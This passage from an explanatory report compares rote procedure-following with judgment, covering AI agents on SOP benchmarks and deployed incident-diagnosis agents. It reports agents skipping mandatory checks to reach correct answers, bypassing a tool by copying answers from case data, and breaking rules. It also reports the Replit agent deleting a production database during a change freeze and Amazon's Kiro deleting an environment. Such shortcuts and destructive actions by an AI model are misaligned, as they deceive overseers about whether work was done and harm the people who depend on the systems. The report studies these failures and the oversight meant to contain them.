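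Stricter enforcement doesn't remove the dilemma. People under pressure to comply want more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and they may not have time to collect it. Giving them more freedom without training leads to more mistaken departures. In the model, pressure tends to lower both d and f, and leniency tends to raise both. Dekker wants organisations to help people tell when to follow a procedure and when to depart from it, but he admits it is unclear how. One of his few concrete examples is an airline pilot's proposal for a procedure that sets in advance which tasks crews should drop first when they are overloaded.

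The disagreement is partly about what procedures are for. Dekker describes two models. In one, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from making sure people follow it. In the other, which he prefers, a procedure is a resource that takes skill to apply, because no text can describe every situation in which it should be used. French-speaking safety specialists make a related distinction between *sécurité réglée* (rule-based safety) and *sécurité gérée* (managed safety), which relies on frontline expertise to handle the unexpected. In 2022, FonCSI, a French industrial safety foundation, held a seminar on the tension between the two.

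The nuclear study gives some support to both models. The question about steam generator pressure shows that even following a step can take skill. But the later threshold for safety injection protected a crew that had misunderstood its situation, because the threshold didn't depend on the crew's diagnosis.

### Work that the records leave out

Aircraft mechanics often have to service a plane between flights. According to research that Dekker cites, their supervisors take a signature on a completed job to mean that the mechanic followed the procedures, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done. They may have done it without the right tools or parts, far from base, and with the next flight half an hour away. They learn ways around these problems, teach them to one another and record them in unofficial notes.

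Some of these departures are probably sensible, but if they stay unofficial and the record contains only a signature, the procedure's author learns nothing from them, and a supervisor who sees planes flying safely has no reason to doubt that the mechanics are following the written steps. After an accident, managers may discover the departures and tighten the rules without providing the missing time or tools.

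Departures from procedure can also grow gradually. A rule written for the worst case looks excessive on an ordinary day. Someone takes a shortcut, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to do the job. The next shortcut then seems like a small change. An airline can easily measure whether its planes leave on time, but measuring how much each shortcut reduces the safety margin is much harder.

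Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition include quick, clear feedback. A mechanic who skips a safety check gets very little, because the plane will usually fly just as well without the check. This weakens the case for trusting experienced people's intuition about which steps they can skip.

### Why improvisation can look better than it is

Dekker criticises studies that attribute accidents to broken rules. One study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' deviation from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. But Dekker says that pilots may deviate just as often on flights that end safely, which researchers can't check by examining only accidents.

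The same objection applies to evidence in favour of improvisation. Dekker points out that crews on American aircraft carriers learned to handle new and heavier aircraft with very little in writing, and that carriers have a remarkable safety record. But researchers study carriers, which they call high-reliability organisations, partly because of that record. A workplace where improvisation regularly caused failed repairs would probably attract less attention. Individual cases have a similar bias. Technicians are likely to talk about finding an obscure fault, but they may never learn that a motor they replaced on a hunch was working.

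Simulator studies reduce this problem. Roth and colleagues knew what the faults were, gave crews at the same plant the same emergencies, and analysed the crews that failed as well as those that succeeded. An observer who didn't know about the leaking valves would probably have counted all seven crews that decided against safety injection as examples of good judgment, when only five were.

However, no crews in the study were told to follow every step literally, so the claim that rote following would have prevented severe core damage comes from analysing the procedures, not from watching anyone try it. The experiments with repair technicians did compare groups with different aids, so they provide better evidence of how much an aid changes the success rate. But the experimenters had often checked the instructions carefully beforehand, so technicians were less likely to encounter the loops, misprints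 and procedures with no way to enter them that were found by watching people use a working plant's procedures.

A stronger study would assign some crews at random to follow the procedures literally, allow others to depart from them, and film both groups handling the same faults.

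## Benchmark experiments with AI agents given written procedures

A plant is unlikely to order half its crews to follow every step literally so that researchers can study what goes wrong. This kind of experiment is easy with AI agents, because researchers can give the same model the same task twice and change only how it receives the procedure. Schabert and Peters (2026) did this in 15,475 trials in *One Step at a Time*. In one condition, the agent had the whole procedure in its instructions. In the other, called *step-level delivery*, software gave the agent one step at a time and released the next only when the agent reported that it had finished.

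### The tasks in SOP-Bench

The tasks came from SOP-Bench, a benchmark (standard set of test tasks) built mainly by researchers at Amazon. A *standard operating procedure* (SOP) is an organisation's official procedure for a recurring task. Each SOP-Bench task gives an agent an SOP, a case to process and a set of software tools. To register a patient, for example, the agent must validate the patient's insurance and assess the medical history and risk factors before giving a final decision. The tools are mocks that return prepared results, so they never time out or break.

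In the first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), two types of agent averaged 27 and 48 percent success. The expanded version, published under the same title (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), has 13 procedures and 2,411 tasks. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average, 72.4 percent, in a scaffold that has the model write out its reasoning between tool calls. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 63.3 percent in the same scaffold. The best score on each procedure ranged from 58 percent for verifying a business to 100 percent for patient intake.

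The two papers differ on where the procedures came from. According to the 2025 paper, a language model wrote them from short descriptions and people checked the results. According to the 2026 paper, experts wrote them and a model refined them. But each of the ten original procedures has the same listed length in both papers, so it isn't clear how much of the text experts wrote. The researchers tried to make the procedures messy by adding irrelevant detail and unnecessary tools.

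### One procedure delivered in two ways

Before the experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote each SOP in the vocabulary of internet technical standards, where "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "MAY" an option. They also named the exact tool for each step and spelled out thresholds and unusual cases. Agents in both conditions used this rewritten text. Those given the whole SOP could read ahead, reorder steps and check their work against later steps, while those given one step at a time had only the current step and what they had already seen.

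The experiments used four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ministral 3 8B is small and cheap, while DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 are much larger.

The researchers measured *raw success*, the share of runs with a correct answer, and *grounded success*, the share in which the agent gave a correct answer and also followed the procedure. They counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the tools that the task was expected to need. If N is the set of expected tools and C is the set of tools the agent called, the condition is

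|C ∩ N| / |N| ≥ 0.5

Adherence is the share of runs that meet this condition. If a task is expected to need six tools, a run meets the condition by using any three of them, in any order.

| | Adherence, whole SOP | Adherence, single steps | Grounded success, whole SOP | Grounded success, single steps | Change in raw success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
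| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model, but only the smallest, Ministral, clearly gained in grounded success, by 6.5 points. Its raw success rose by just 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, so about two thirds of the grounded gain came from answers it had already been getting right without following the SOP. The pattern resembles the Air Force's F-16 test, in which general technicians gained more from computer guidance than specialists did. Ministral could carry out individual steps but often failed to work out the whole sequence from a long document. The larger models could mostly do this without help.

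Schabert and Peters attribute the larger models' losses in raw success to the removal of shortcuts, since an agent that has to carry out each step can no longer guess the answer. This can't fully explain the result for GLM 5. Removing shortcuts lowers raw success but leaves grounded success unchanged, and GLM 5's grounded success fell by 2.9 points. It must have failed some tasks that it could solve by following the whole SOP. (This fall depends on how the researchers average the results. If every procedure counts equally, rather than every trial, GLM 5 gains 0.8 points.)

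Giving the models single steps instead of the whole SOP also made the larger ones more predictable. When classifying dangerous goods, GLM 5 used six different tool sequences with the whole SOP but always the same one with single steps. Across all procedures, the share of runs that followed the most common sequence rose to between 77 and 79 percent for the three larger models, although the rise for Kimi could be due to chance. Ministral reached only 58 percent, and it used more distinct sequences with single steps, going from 44 to 85 when classifying videos. A supervisor could be fairly sure that Ministral had called most of the right tools, but not of their order.

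Giving the model one step at a time costs 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per trial as giving it the whole SOP, because the model has to reread the growing conversation at every step. With single steps, Ministral costs about 1.5 cents per grounded answer, and Kimi costs roughly 3.5 times as much. But Kimi is accurate without single steps, and with the whole SOP it costs about 2.5 cents per grounded answer and succeeds far more often than Ministral.

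### The trouble with branches

The effect of step-level delivery varied widely between procedures. It raised grounded success by an average of 39.8 points in traffic spoofing detection, a fraud check in which the models had often ignored the SOP. DeepSeek's grounded success there rose from 9 to 68 percent. But grounded success fell by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14 points in the harder of two procedures for detecting abuse of a referral scheme.

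Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to branching. In some decision trees, an agent needs to know what comes later to handle the current step well, and step-level delivery prevents it from looking ahead. Results on the two referral procedures offer some support. Nandi and colleagues designed these as a simple and a complex version of the same job, with three and seven possible outcomes. The loss from step-level delivery was 6.4 points on the simple version, less than half the loss on the complex one. The three larger models could handle the complex version when given the whole SOP, scoring 94 to 96 percent, but they scored 83 to 85 percent when given single steps.

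Some branching procedures can be followed without looking ahead. In the five-question pump tree, each answer determines the next question, so a technician could do just as well receiving the questions one at a time. Looking ahead becomes necessary when a later step can change what an earlier one means. In one SOP from another benchmark, SOP-Maze, Step 9 takes priority over Step 3 if a customer's request involves both. An agent that has received only Step 3 cannot apply this rule.

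SOP-Maze uses real procedures from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. In the first version, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 397 tasks from 23 business scenarios. The models had to give the right answer or decision but did not use tools. Some procedures are *wide*, with more than ten options at a single point and about 58 possible endings. Others are *deep*, with long chains of steps that depend on one another.

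The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, scored 46 out of 100, but partial credit inflates this score. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2 of a point, and the model got only 132 tasks, about a third, fully right. It scored 64 on deep procedures and 32 on wide ones. The version of the benchmark in Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) divides the same tasks into 3,422 subtasks. The 18 models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

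Wang and colleagues use the term *route blindness* for taking a wrong branch or jumping to a step out of order. In deep procedures, models often skipped steps because they wrongly concluded that the conditions for a later step were already met. Models also had more trouble applying many rules at once than applying them separately. In one scenario, accuracy rose sharply when the researchers left the full SOP in place but asked about only one rule. In another, two of the best models calculated a customer-service agent's reply times correctly in only 30 and 40 percent of cases as part of the full task, but in 90 percent when asked for the calculation alone.

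This helps explain why giving a small model one instruction at a time reduces confusion but hides rules that connect distant steps. Software that tracks the branches might avoid this trade-off. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support agents, includes a design in which software uses the result of each tool call to determine which branch applies, then gives the agent only the instructions and tools for that branch. Schabert and Peters suggest a similar extension of their system.

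### Right answers without the checks

One SOP-Bench procedure covers verifying a business, the kind of check that financial firms make on their customers. When models were given the whole SOP, 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers on this task came from runs that skipped the prescribed checks. DeepSeek, for example, got 73 of the 90 cases right but skipped the checks in 36 of those 73.

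When the agents received the procedure one step at a time, DeepSeek got only 35 cases right, all after doing the checks. Kimi's correct answers fell from 71 to 54, but it had skipped the checks in 34 of the 71 and skipped none in the 54. Both agents therefore gave fewer correct answers with step-level delivery. If unchecked answers are worthless to the firm, however, DeepSeek stayed about the same, going from 37 useful answers to 35, and Kimi improved from 37 to 54.

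Clearer procedures may make this kind of guessing easier. In a preliminary study, Schabert and Peters found that DeepSeek reached 0.3 percent of its correct answers without following the original SOPs. That share rose to 5.1 percent after they rewrote the SOPs with exact rules. Exact thresholds apparently let the model infer an answer from the case details without running the checks.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for reaching the right end state while violating mandatory constraints. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, found the same problem in newer models. The agents achieved everything the task required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke at least one rule, for instance by acting without permission or before they had the necessary evidence. Even Claude Opus 5, which completed the most cases (81.6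 percent), broke a rule in 36 percent of the cases it completed. Agents seem to take more shortcuts when the work is difficult. The share of completed runs with a broken rule was 11 percent on the easiest cases and 45 percent on the hardest.

How much a violation matters depends on the rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score on a customer-service benchmark, and found violations in 48. One very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Few supervisors would consider that as serious as approving a business without checking it.

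### The faulty barcode tool

Schabert and Peters left one SOP-Bench procedure, warehouse package inspection, out of their results. In this procedure, the agent has to call a tool that is supposed to check whether a package's barcode matches the order, then choose its next steps based on the result. The mock tool reported a match whenever the purchase order number was even, regardless of the barcode. Its result contradicted the benchmark's answer key in 62 of 150 cases (41 percent), so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 58.7 percent.

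In the preliminary study, DeepSeek scored 45 percent on this procedure when given single steps, although the record of each step showed that it had followed the SOP correctly in every trial. (Other problems in the tools account for the gap between 45 and 58.7 percent.) It scored higher, 57 percent, when given the whole SOP because it bypassed the tool. It read the correct barcode result, which happened to be in the information supplied with each case, and inferred the rest.

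Schabert and Peters conclude from this that higher accuracy can be misleading, because the agent with the better score had not inspected anything. The faulty tool is also a real example of a mistake that is hard to spot because the procedure appears to fit.

The bypass should not count as good judgment, however. An agent that had spotted the fault would have compared the tool's result with the information in the case and reported the conflict. If an agent just copies the answer from the case, it will skip the tool whether or not the tool works. In the model's terms, such an agent has a high rate of justified departures (d) in the warehouse, but an equally high rate of unjustified ones (f) everywhere else.

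The defect may also have affected SOP-Bench's published scores. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best agent that Nandi and colleagues tested on this procedure, scored 69 percent. They used 200 cases instead of 150, but if the tool was wrong about as often in those, no agent could have scored that high by trusting it. Claude 4.1 Opus may therefore have sometimes departed from the procedure, even though the benchmark is meant to test whether agents follow it.

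### How much of the gain comes from withholding steps

In the preliminary study, rewriting the SOPs raised DeepSeek's grounded success from 60.6 to 78.4 percent, while delivering the rewritten SOPs step by step left it almost unchanged at 77.8 percent. The rewrites helped by naming the tools and stating the thresholds and exceptions. Adding only words like "MUST" had almost no effect in earlier trials. In the experiments with repair technicians, better information could also bring large gains without a fixed sequence. Schabert and Peters did not deliver the original SOPs in steps, so they can't tell whether delivering a badly written procedure that way would make up for its flaws.

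Step-level delivery also combines several changes. The agent reads shorter instructions, cannot see ahead, and gets extra guidance at each step, such as an instruction to treat an empty tool result as a success. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. They suggest a version in which the agent sees one step at a time but can ask to see any other step. If that worked as well, developers could keep the benefit of short instructions without hiding the rest of the procedure, and might avoid some of the losses on branching tasks.

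Step-level delivery also had an advantage during preparation. In early runs of the customer-service procedure, step-level delivery scored 14 points lower than the whole SOP. The step records showed that this was because the agent reached the rule for escalated cases before the rule for resolved ones. An AI tool reordered the rules in under a minute, and the gap shrank to four points. Supervisors could use step records to repair procedures in the same way, which is a real benefit. But the researchers used only step records to find such problems, and they did so on the same tasks they later used for the main test. They made no similar effort to fix whatever had confused agents given the whole SOP.

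The measure of adherence is also lenient. It doesn't account for the order of the calls, the information the agent sent to each tool, or whether the agent used the results. Moving the threshold from half of the tools to 30 or 70 percent changes little. But if a run has to include every expected tool, adherence falls with single steps, from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi, even though both models became more likely to call at least half of the tools.

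That reversal isn't decisive either, because some branches don't need every tool, and SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. Schabert and Peters built one such list from successful runs with the whole SOP and another from successful runs with step-level delivery. Each method looked better on the list built from its own runs, by about the same amount. The reduction in answers without the required checks held for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the larger models it depends on the definition.

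The accuracy results have a similar problem. For two branching procedures, the researchers took the expected tools from successful runs that used the whole SOP. Excluding both procedures raises Ministral's gain in grounded success to 8.8 points and gives DeepSeek a gain of 5 points. But one of them is video classification, where step-level delivery did worst, so excluding it may hide a real weakness as well as remove a biased measure.

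### Troubleshooting a customer's phone

τ²-bench includes tasks much closer to fault diagnosis. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, put an agent in charge of technical support for a phone company. A customer, played by another language model, reports a problem such as having no mobile data. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. Most tasks combine several faults, up to nine at once, and the agent succeeds if the phone works at the end.

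Barres and colleagues compared two written policies, one of which had more specific steps for each type of problem. These extra steps slightly improved the success of both models tested, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. But when the agents already had the exact list of actions that would solve the problem, the detailed steps made them do worse. The researchers suspect that the extra text confused the agents.

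GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25 when they had to direct the customer instead of operating the phone themselves. An agent that can follow a procedure well on its own may therefore be noticeably worse at leading a technician through it.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49 percent. By late November 2026, two models shared the top score of 99.1 percent in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. One was GLM-5.2, a successor to the GLM 5 in the step-level experiment. More detailed steps can hardly help such models on these tasks, so the 2025 comparison mainly shows what weaker models needed.

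The researchers used a language model to write the policies from the tasks and their solutions, then refined everything together. Because the procedures were made to fit the faults, near-perfect scores don't show that the models can handle faults the procedures don't cover. Diagnosing failures in real online services is harder. When Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) appeared in May, frontier models scored below 50 percent at finding the causes of such failures from logs and other records. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to missing procedures alone.

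### From office procedures to equipment faults

Most SOP-Bench procedures are office work, such as sorting emails, flagging content and registering patients. In many of them, the procedure largely defines the right answer. For example, the hazard class of a package is whatever the scoring rules produce. In troubleshooting, the fault exists regardless of the procedure, and a technician who fixes a jammed pump can confirm the repair by turning on the tap. A firm that approves a business without checking it has not done its job, even if the business is honest, but a technician who skips four questions and finds the jam by measuring the motor current has diagnosed the fault. Skipped checks matter more in troubleshooting when nobody can easily test the result, as with a safety device that operates only in an emergency.

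Aircraft inspection is the one SOP-Bench procedure that resembles equipment maintenance, and its results give little reason to prefer either form of delivery. Grounded success was an average of 2.2 points lower with single steps, but the number of tasks was small.

The main experiment also didn't compare following a procedure with using independent judgment. The agents had a procedure in both conditions, and in every task except the warehouse one, the procedure was meant to cover every case. The results are therefore evidence about Pc, the success rate on covered faults, and how it changes when software enforces the order of steps. They don't show how well the same models would do with only a description of the system, or how often the models would depart wisely from a procedure that didn't fit.

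*SupChain-Bench* tests agents on long supply-chain tasks with many tools. The strongest and most consistent tool use came from an agent that received no standard operating procedure (SOP) and wrote its own. This suggests that agents may not always need a procedure written by someone else. Part of the benefit of a procedure may come from having an explicit plan.

Researchers have begun to build tests with actual faults. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) uses a simulated appliance and measures whether agents complete the task and how inefficiently they search for the fault. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) covers computer networks and, among other things, compares an agent that has written playbooks for families of faults with one that has the same tools but no playbooks. The first agent also has helper scripts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the playbooks.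 Some of the benchmark's trouble reports name the wrong device or cause, a problem that tests based on office procedures rarely include. An agent that trusts such a report could choose the wrong playbook, even if it then follows every step correctly.

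## Deployed incident-diagnosis agents and reported failures

Some large companies already use agents to diagnose faults in their own online services, where nobody knows the cause in advance. Monitoring software continuously measures each service's performance, such as how many requests succeed and how long they take. When a figure crosses a set limit, the software opens an *incident* and alerts the engineer on call. The engineer works out which team owns the problem, narrows down the faulty part, finds the cause and restores the service, perhaps by rolling back a new release. Zhao and colleagues add a final stage, in which the team updates its monitors and documents with what it learned. For a familiar kind of incident, the engineer follows a *troubleshooting guide*, the SOP for diagnosing that kind.

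### A guide for a drop in availability

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StepFly*, describe a real guide for incidents in which a large Microsoft service becomes less available. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Search the service's logs for the type of error that is rising most.
2. Look for that error in a list of known problems. If it is there, stop.
3. Check whether a new release is going out. If the error comes from a recently changed file, roll back the release.
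4. Compare the service's availability with that of an upstream service. If the two closely track each other, transfer the incident to the upstream team.
5. If nothing has matched, call an engineer.

The first step alone requires a 51-line database query, into which the engineer has to copy 11 details from the incident report.

Unlike the pump tree, this guide has an ending for faults it doesn't cover. But an uncovered fault reaches that ending only if every earlier check is negative. For example, if two services lose availability together because both depend on a third, step 4 would send the incident to the wrong team.

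The order of the checks also looks inefficient. The guide checks the other service last, although that service caused about 73 percent of the incidents handled with this guide. By the reasoning behind the half-split technique, the guide should probably check such a likely cause first unless the check is slow. StepFly, which Mao and colleagues built to carry out these guides, can run the three checks at the same time. The researchers worked with engineers to revise seven guides to allow this, and running up to five steps at once cut the time for those guides by an average of 51 percent.

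Mao and colleagues consider the revised availability guide equivalent to the original, but the two can lead to different conclusions if more than one check is positive. The original would recommend rolling back a suspicious release without checking upstream, while the revised version stops at whichever check finishes first.

### Defects in working guides

Before building StepFly, the researchers studied 92 guides from nine Microsoft teams, chosen partly because engineers had used them often in recent months. Most had 5 to 15 steps. Two reviewers read each guide line by line and recorded anything that would cause trouble for an agent.

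Unclear or missing instructions made up 37 percent of the problems. A common example was a condition that gave no number, like the nuclear procedures' caution about conditions that "degrade". Another 27 percent involved database queries, often with an old time range written into them. Missing information about data accounted for 20 percent, poor formatting for 10 percent, and unclear or wrong next steps for 5 percent. Mao and colleagues concluded that most of the guides were not ready for automation.

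These categories are more about whether someone can follow a guide than whether it leads to the right cause. A clear guide can still be out of date. Zhao and colleagues warn that a procedure that resolved an earlier incident may become unsafe after the service's design changes.

### Turning a guide into a graph

StepFly prepares each guide before any incident occurs. A language model turns the text into a *dependency graph*, in which each point is a step and each arrow shows which result leads to which next step. The guide's authors then check the graph. In tests on 15 guides, the model identified the steps almost perfectly but made more mistakes with the arrows, sometimes adding a connection that wasn't in the guide or oversimplifying a condition.

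During an incident, a scheduler uses the graph to decide which step can start and assigns it to an agent that may work only on that step. When the agent finishes, it opens the arrow that matches its result and closes the others. For example, if no release is going out, the agent opens the arrow to the upstream check and closes the one to the code changes. The next step can start only when every arrow leading to it has been opened or closed and at least one is open. An agent that has high confidence in an answer after step 1 cannot skip to a conclusion, because the scheduler hasn't started any later step. It also cannot loop between steps, as one of the nuclear crews did, because the graph has no arrows leading back.

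This resembles step-level delivery, except that each agent also sees the whole guide and the results so far. Although the agent cannot carry out later steps, it can read them, which should help when one of them affects the meaning of the current step.

StepFly also turns the guide's database queries into forms. The model supplies the values, and software inserts them into the engineer's original query.

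Mao and colleagues tested the system on 80 past incidents, using the same 15 guides. They compared it with a ReAct agent, which works through the guide by alternating between reasoning and action, and with TaskWeaver, in which one model plans the work and another writes code to carry it out. The table shows the share of successful runs.

| Model | ReAct | TaskWeaver | StepFly without query forms | StepFly |
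|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3% | 80.0% | 91.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.3% | 68.1% | 73.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 92.5% |
| Grok-3 | 72.5% | 80.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |

The ReAct agent often stopped partway or wrote a faulty query, while TaskWeaver mainly failed by carrying out the wrong steps. With GPT-4.1, StepFly kept most of its advantage without the query forms, so controlling the order of steps seems to have mattered more than the forms. The forms added about ten points for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o. All four models are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

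### What the 94 percent measures

A run counted as successful if the agent's path through the guide and its conclusion both matched the human label for that incident. An agent that went straight to the upstream service and correctly identified it as the cause would fail because it skipped the earlier checks. An agent that went through every check, found nothing and called an engineer would pass if the label had the same ending, even though the cause would still be unknown.

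The figure therefore mainly measures how reliably the system follows a guide. It doesn't show how often incidents fall outside the guides, or whether the agent could have diagnosed them if it had been free to continue. The guides were also better than usual, because experienced engineers had revised all 15 to remove the kinds of defects found in the earlier study. The two rival systems used the revised guides too, so the comparison is fair, but any of the systems might do worse with the guides most teams have.

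Microsoft has deployed a prototype incident-diagnosis agent. More than 70 teams' monitors trigger it hundreds of times a week. Mao and colleagues report that the median time to mitigate an incident has fallen by about 34 percent, but they don't describe a comparison group, so other changes may account for part of the improvement. The prototype mainly reads logs and other data, and engineers review its conclusions before changing anything.

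Zhao and colleagues cite a test that comes closer to comparing procedures with judgment. Flow-of-Action, which builds SOPs into an agent's investigation, located 64 percent of the faults in a test system, while a ReAct agent without that guidance located 35.5 percent. The score measures whether the agent found the fault, regardless of the path it took. However, the researchers who ran the test introduced the faults themselves, so the gain depends on how well the SOPs covered those faults.

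### Consulting procedures first

Tencent's SiriusHelper starts with SOPs but can go beyond them. Shen, Liu and colleagues describe it in *SiriusHelper* (2026) as an assistant for users of the company's data-processing platform who need help, for instance because a job has failed. For specialised faults, it can draw on four levels of knowledge. The top level contains 679 SOPs, each describing a problem, its cause, and the steps for investigating and fixing it. Below these are internal documents, then the web, and finally the model's general knowledge.

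SiriusHelper repeatedly decides whether it has enough evidence to answer. If it doesn't, it can fetch data such as the job's logs, search the same level again or move to the next one. It keeps looking at the point where StepFly, following its availability guide, calls an engineer. In the model's terms, SiriusHelper has discretion to depart from the SOPs when they don't seem to fit.

Shen and colleagues tested the agent on 100 difficult support tickets for which engineers had identified the cause. It diagnosed 73 correctly, compared with 63 without the SOPs, 66 without the internal documents and 71 without the web. The SOPs also reduced the average number of retrieval rounds from 2.1 to 1.3, but the agent could diagnose most of these faults without them. The ten-ticket difference comes from a single run and could be partly due to chance. If any of the SOPs came from the tested tickets, it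 would also overstate their value for new faults.

After deployment, SiriusHelper resolved 33.5 percent of one week's queries without a support ticket, so about two thirds still needed a person. The 33.5 percent may be slightly too high, since users who give up don't open tickets either. Shen and colleagues estimate that SiriusHelper reduced tickets by about 20.8 percent after its launch in September 2025. This estimate adjusts for growth in the platform's use, because there were 24 percent more tickets in 2025 than in 2024. It therefore depends on how many tickets there would have been without the assistant, which nobody can observe.

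### Choosing the right guide

A system like StepFly is useful only if it starts with the right guide. Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 guides, according to *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026). *TSG Suggester* (Pan, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of matching 314 past incidents to 112 guides. Incident reports describe symptoms, such as customers being unable to sign in, while guides tend to describe remedies, such as restarting certain machines, so the two may share few words. The best method used a language model to restate each section of a guide as the problem it solves, and also matched details such as error codes.

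This method ranked the right guide first for 55 percent of incidents and among the top five for 82 percent. If an agent always took the first suggestion and then followed the guide correctly 94 percent of the time, it would succeed in about 52 percent of incidents. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different sets of incidents. It may also be too low, since the "right" guide was the one the engineer had recorded using, and another might have worked as well or better.

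Pan and colleagues recommend showing engineers five suggested guides, because a person can dismiss four wrong ones in seconds but may lose minutes by following one of them. An agent working alone needs some other way to notice that it has the wrong guide. Enforcing the order of steps doesn't help it notice, and may make matters worse by making it follow the wrong guide to the end.

### When agents write the guides

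FixItFlow, a system built by Unnikrishnan and colleagues, writes new guides from records of past incidents. It uses only resolved incidents with at least six comments from engineers, and its instructions require the model to copy every command character by character from those comments. If an engineer wrote that she had restarted a service but didn't give the command, the guide has to leave the command out. This rule should prevent invented commands, but the model can still copy a command that was wrong or that suited only the original incident.

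The 26 engineers who completed a survey gave the guides mixed reviews: 61.5 percent rated their clarity positively, 42.3 percent their factual accuracy, 23.1 percent their completeness and 19.2 percent the guides overall. The published summary also gives a positive rate of zero among the 13 who answered a question about adopting a guide with minor edits. But the average answer was 0.23, which is what three yeses would produce if the researchers coded yes as one and no as zero. The zero may therefore be a scoring error, though three out of 13 is still low.

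Unnikrishnan and colleagues also report that engineers mitigated incidents with linked guides 2.3 times faster than incidents without them. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of the guides FixItFlow wrote. Teams are also more likely to have guides for familiar problems, which engineers would probably solve faster anyway.

SiriusHelper goes further because it can add to the SOPs it consults first. After engineers resolve a ticket, one model drafts an SOP from the conversation and another edits it. The system does this three times and compares the causes named in the drafts. If they agree closely enough, the SOP enters the top level of the knowledge base. Otherwise, it goes to an expert. Agreement shows that the models read the ticket consistently, but all three drafts can repeat an engineer's mistake. The system does discard tickets that ended with a temporary workaround, and labels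 each SOP with its origin so that engineers can trace and correct it.

An agent bound by such an SOP is following a procedure it helped create. Its supervisor still gets some predictability but loses much of the benefit of having someone other than the agent decide what it should do. The problem could grow as engineers rely more on the assistant. Suppose it wrongly blames a configuration setting, and an engineer accepts the diagnosis and closes the ticket when the fault happens to disappear. The system could then turn the mistake into an SOP and give that SOP priority over better evidence next time.

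Zhao and colleagues warn about the same kind of feedback. They recommend that each stored procedure list its owner, its validation date and the service versions it applies to, and that teams keep only lessons from incidents with verified outcomes. None of the studies they reviewed showed that an agent's stored experience reduced the resources needed to resolve a later incident.

### How much agents may change

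A mistaken procedure does less damage if the agent following it can only investigate. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, only two systems could go beyond investigating without a new human decision. Nissist carries out the steps for which its developers have supplied tools and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. STRATUS can act alone but must be able to undo its changes. Researchers tested Nissist with 20 engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS on interactive benchmarks. Neither test shows whether the system improves recovery in a working service.

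The audit found no system in which an agent makes each change after a person approves it, the category between these two and the read-only investigators. This is surprising, because such approval seems the natural next step for a system like StepFly.

The survey recommends increasing the agent's authority in stages. A team first replays old incidents, then lets the agent investigate live ones without changing anything, then allows actions that a person has approved. The agent should make a few kinds of reversible change by itself only after repeated success, and it should lose that permission if the service or its tools change substantially. Zhao and colleagues also recommend keeping passwords, access tokens and general command-line access away from the model. General-purpose coding agents often have much more freedom than this.

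### Three destructive actions

News reports of failures can help readers tell whether an agent broke an instruction or never received the relevant one, and whether it had access it didn't need. Readers can't use them to estimate how often agents do damage, because successful repairs are rarely reported.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It later described its action as a reaction to empty query results. The deletion violated a freeze Lemkin had declared on all changes. Tom's Hardware quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

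Replit's agent also had access that it shouldn't have had. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he called "unacceptable". In the statement reproduced by NDTV, he said Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically, and he promised a refund and an investigation. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent said that nobody could reverse the deletion, but the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

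The second case, from December 2025, involved Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. The Decoder summarises a *Financial Times* report in which four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro to change a system used by customers. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An Amazon employee also said that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue and had not intervened.

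Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access rights, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It adds that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it can push changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

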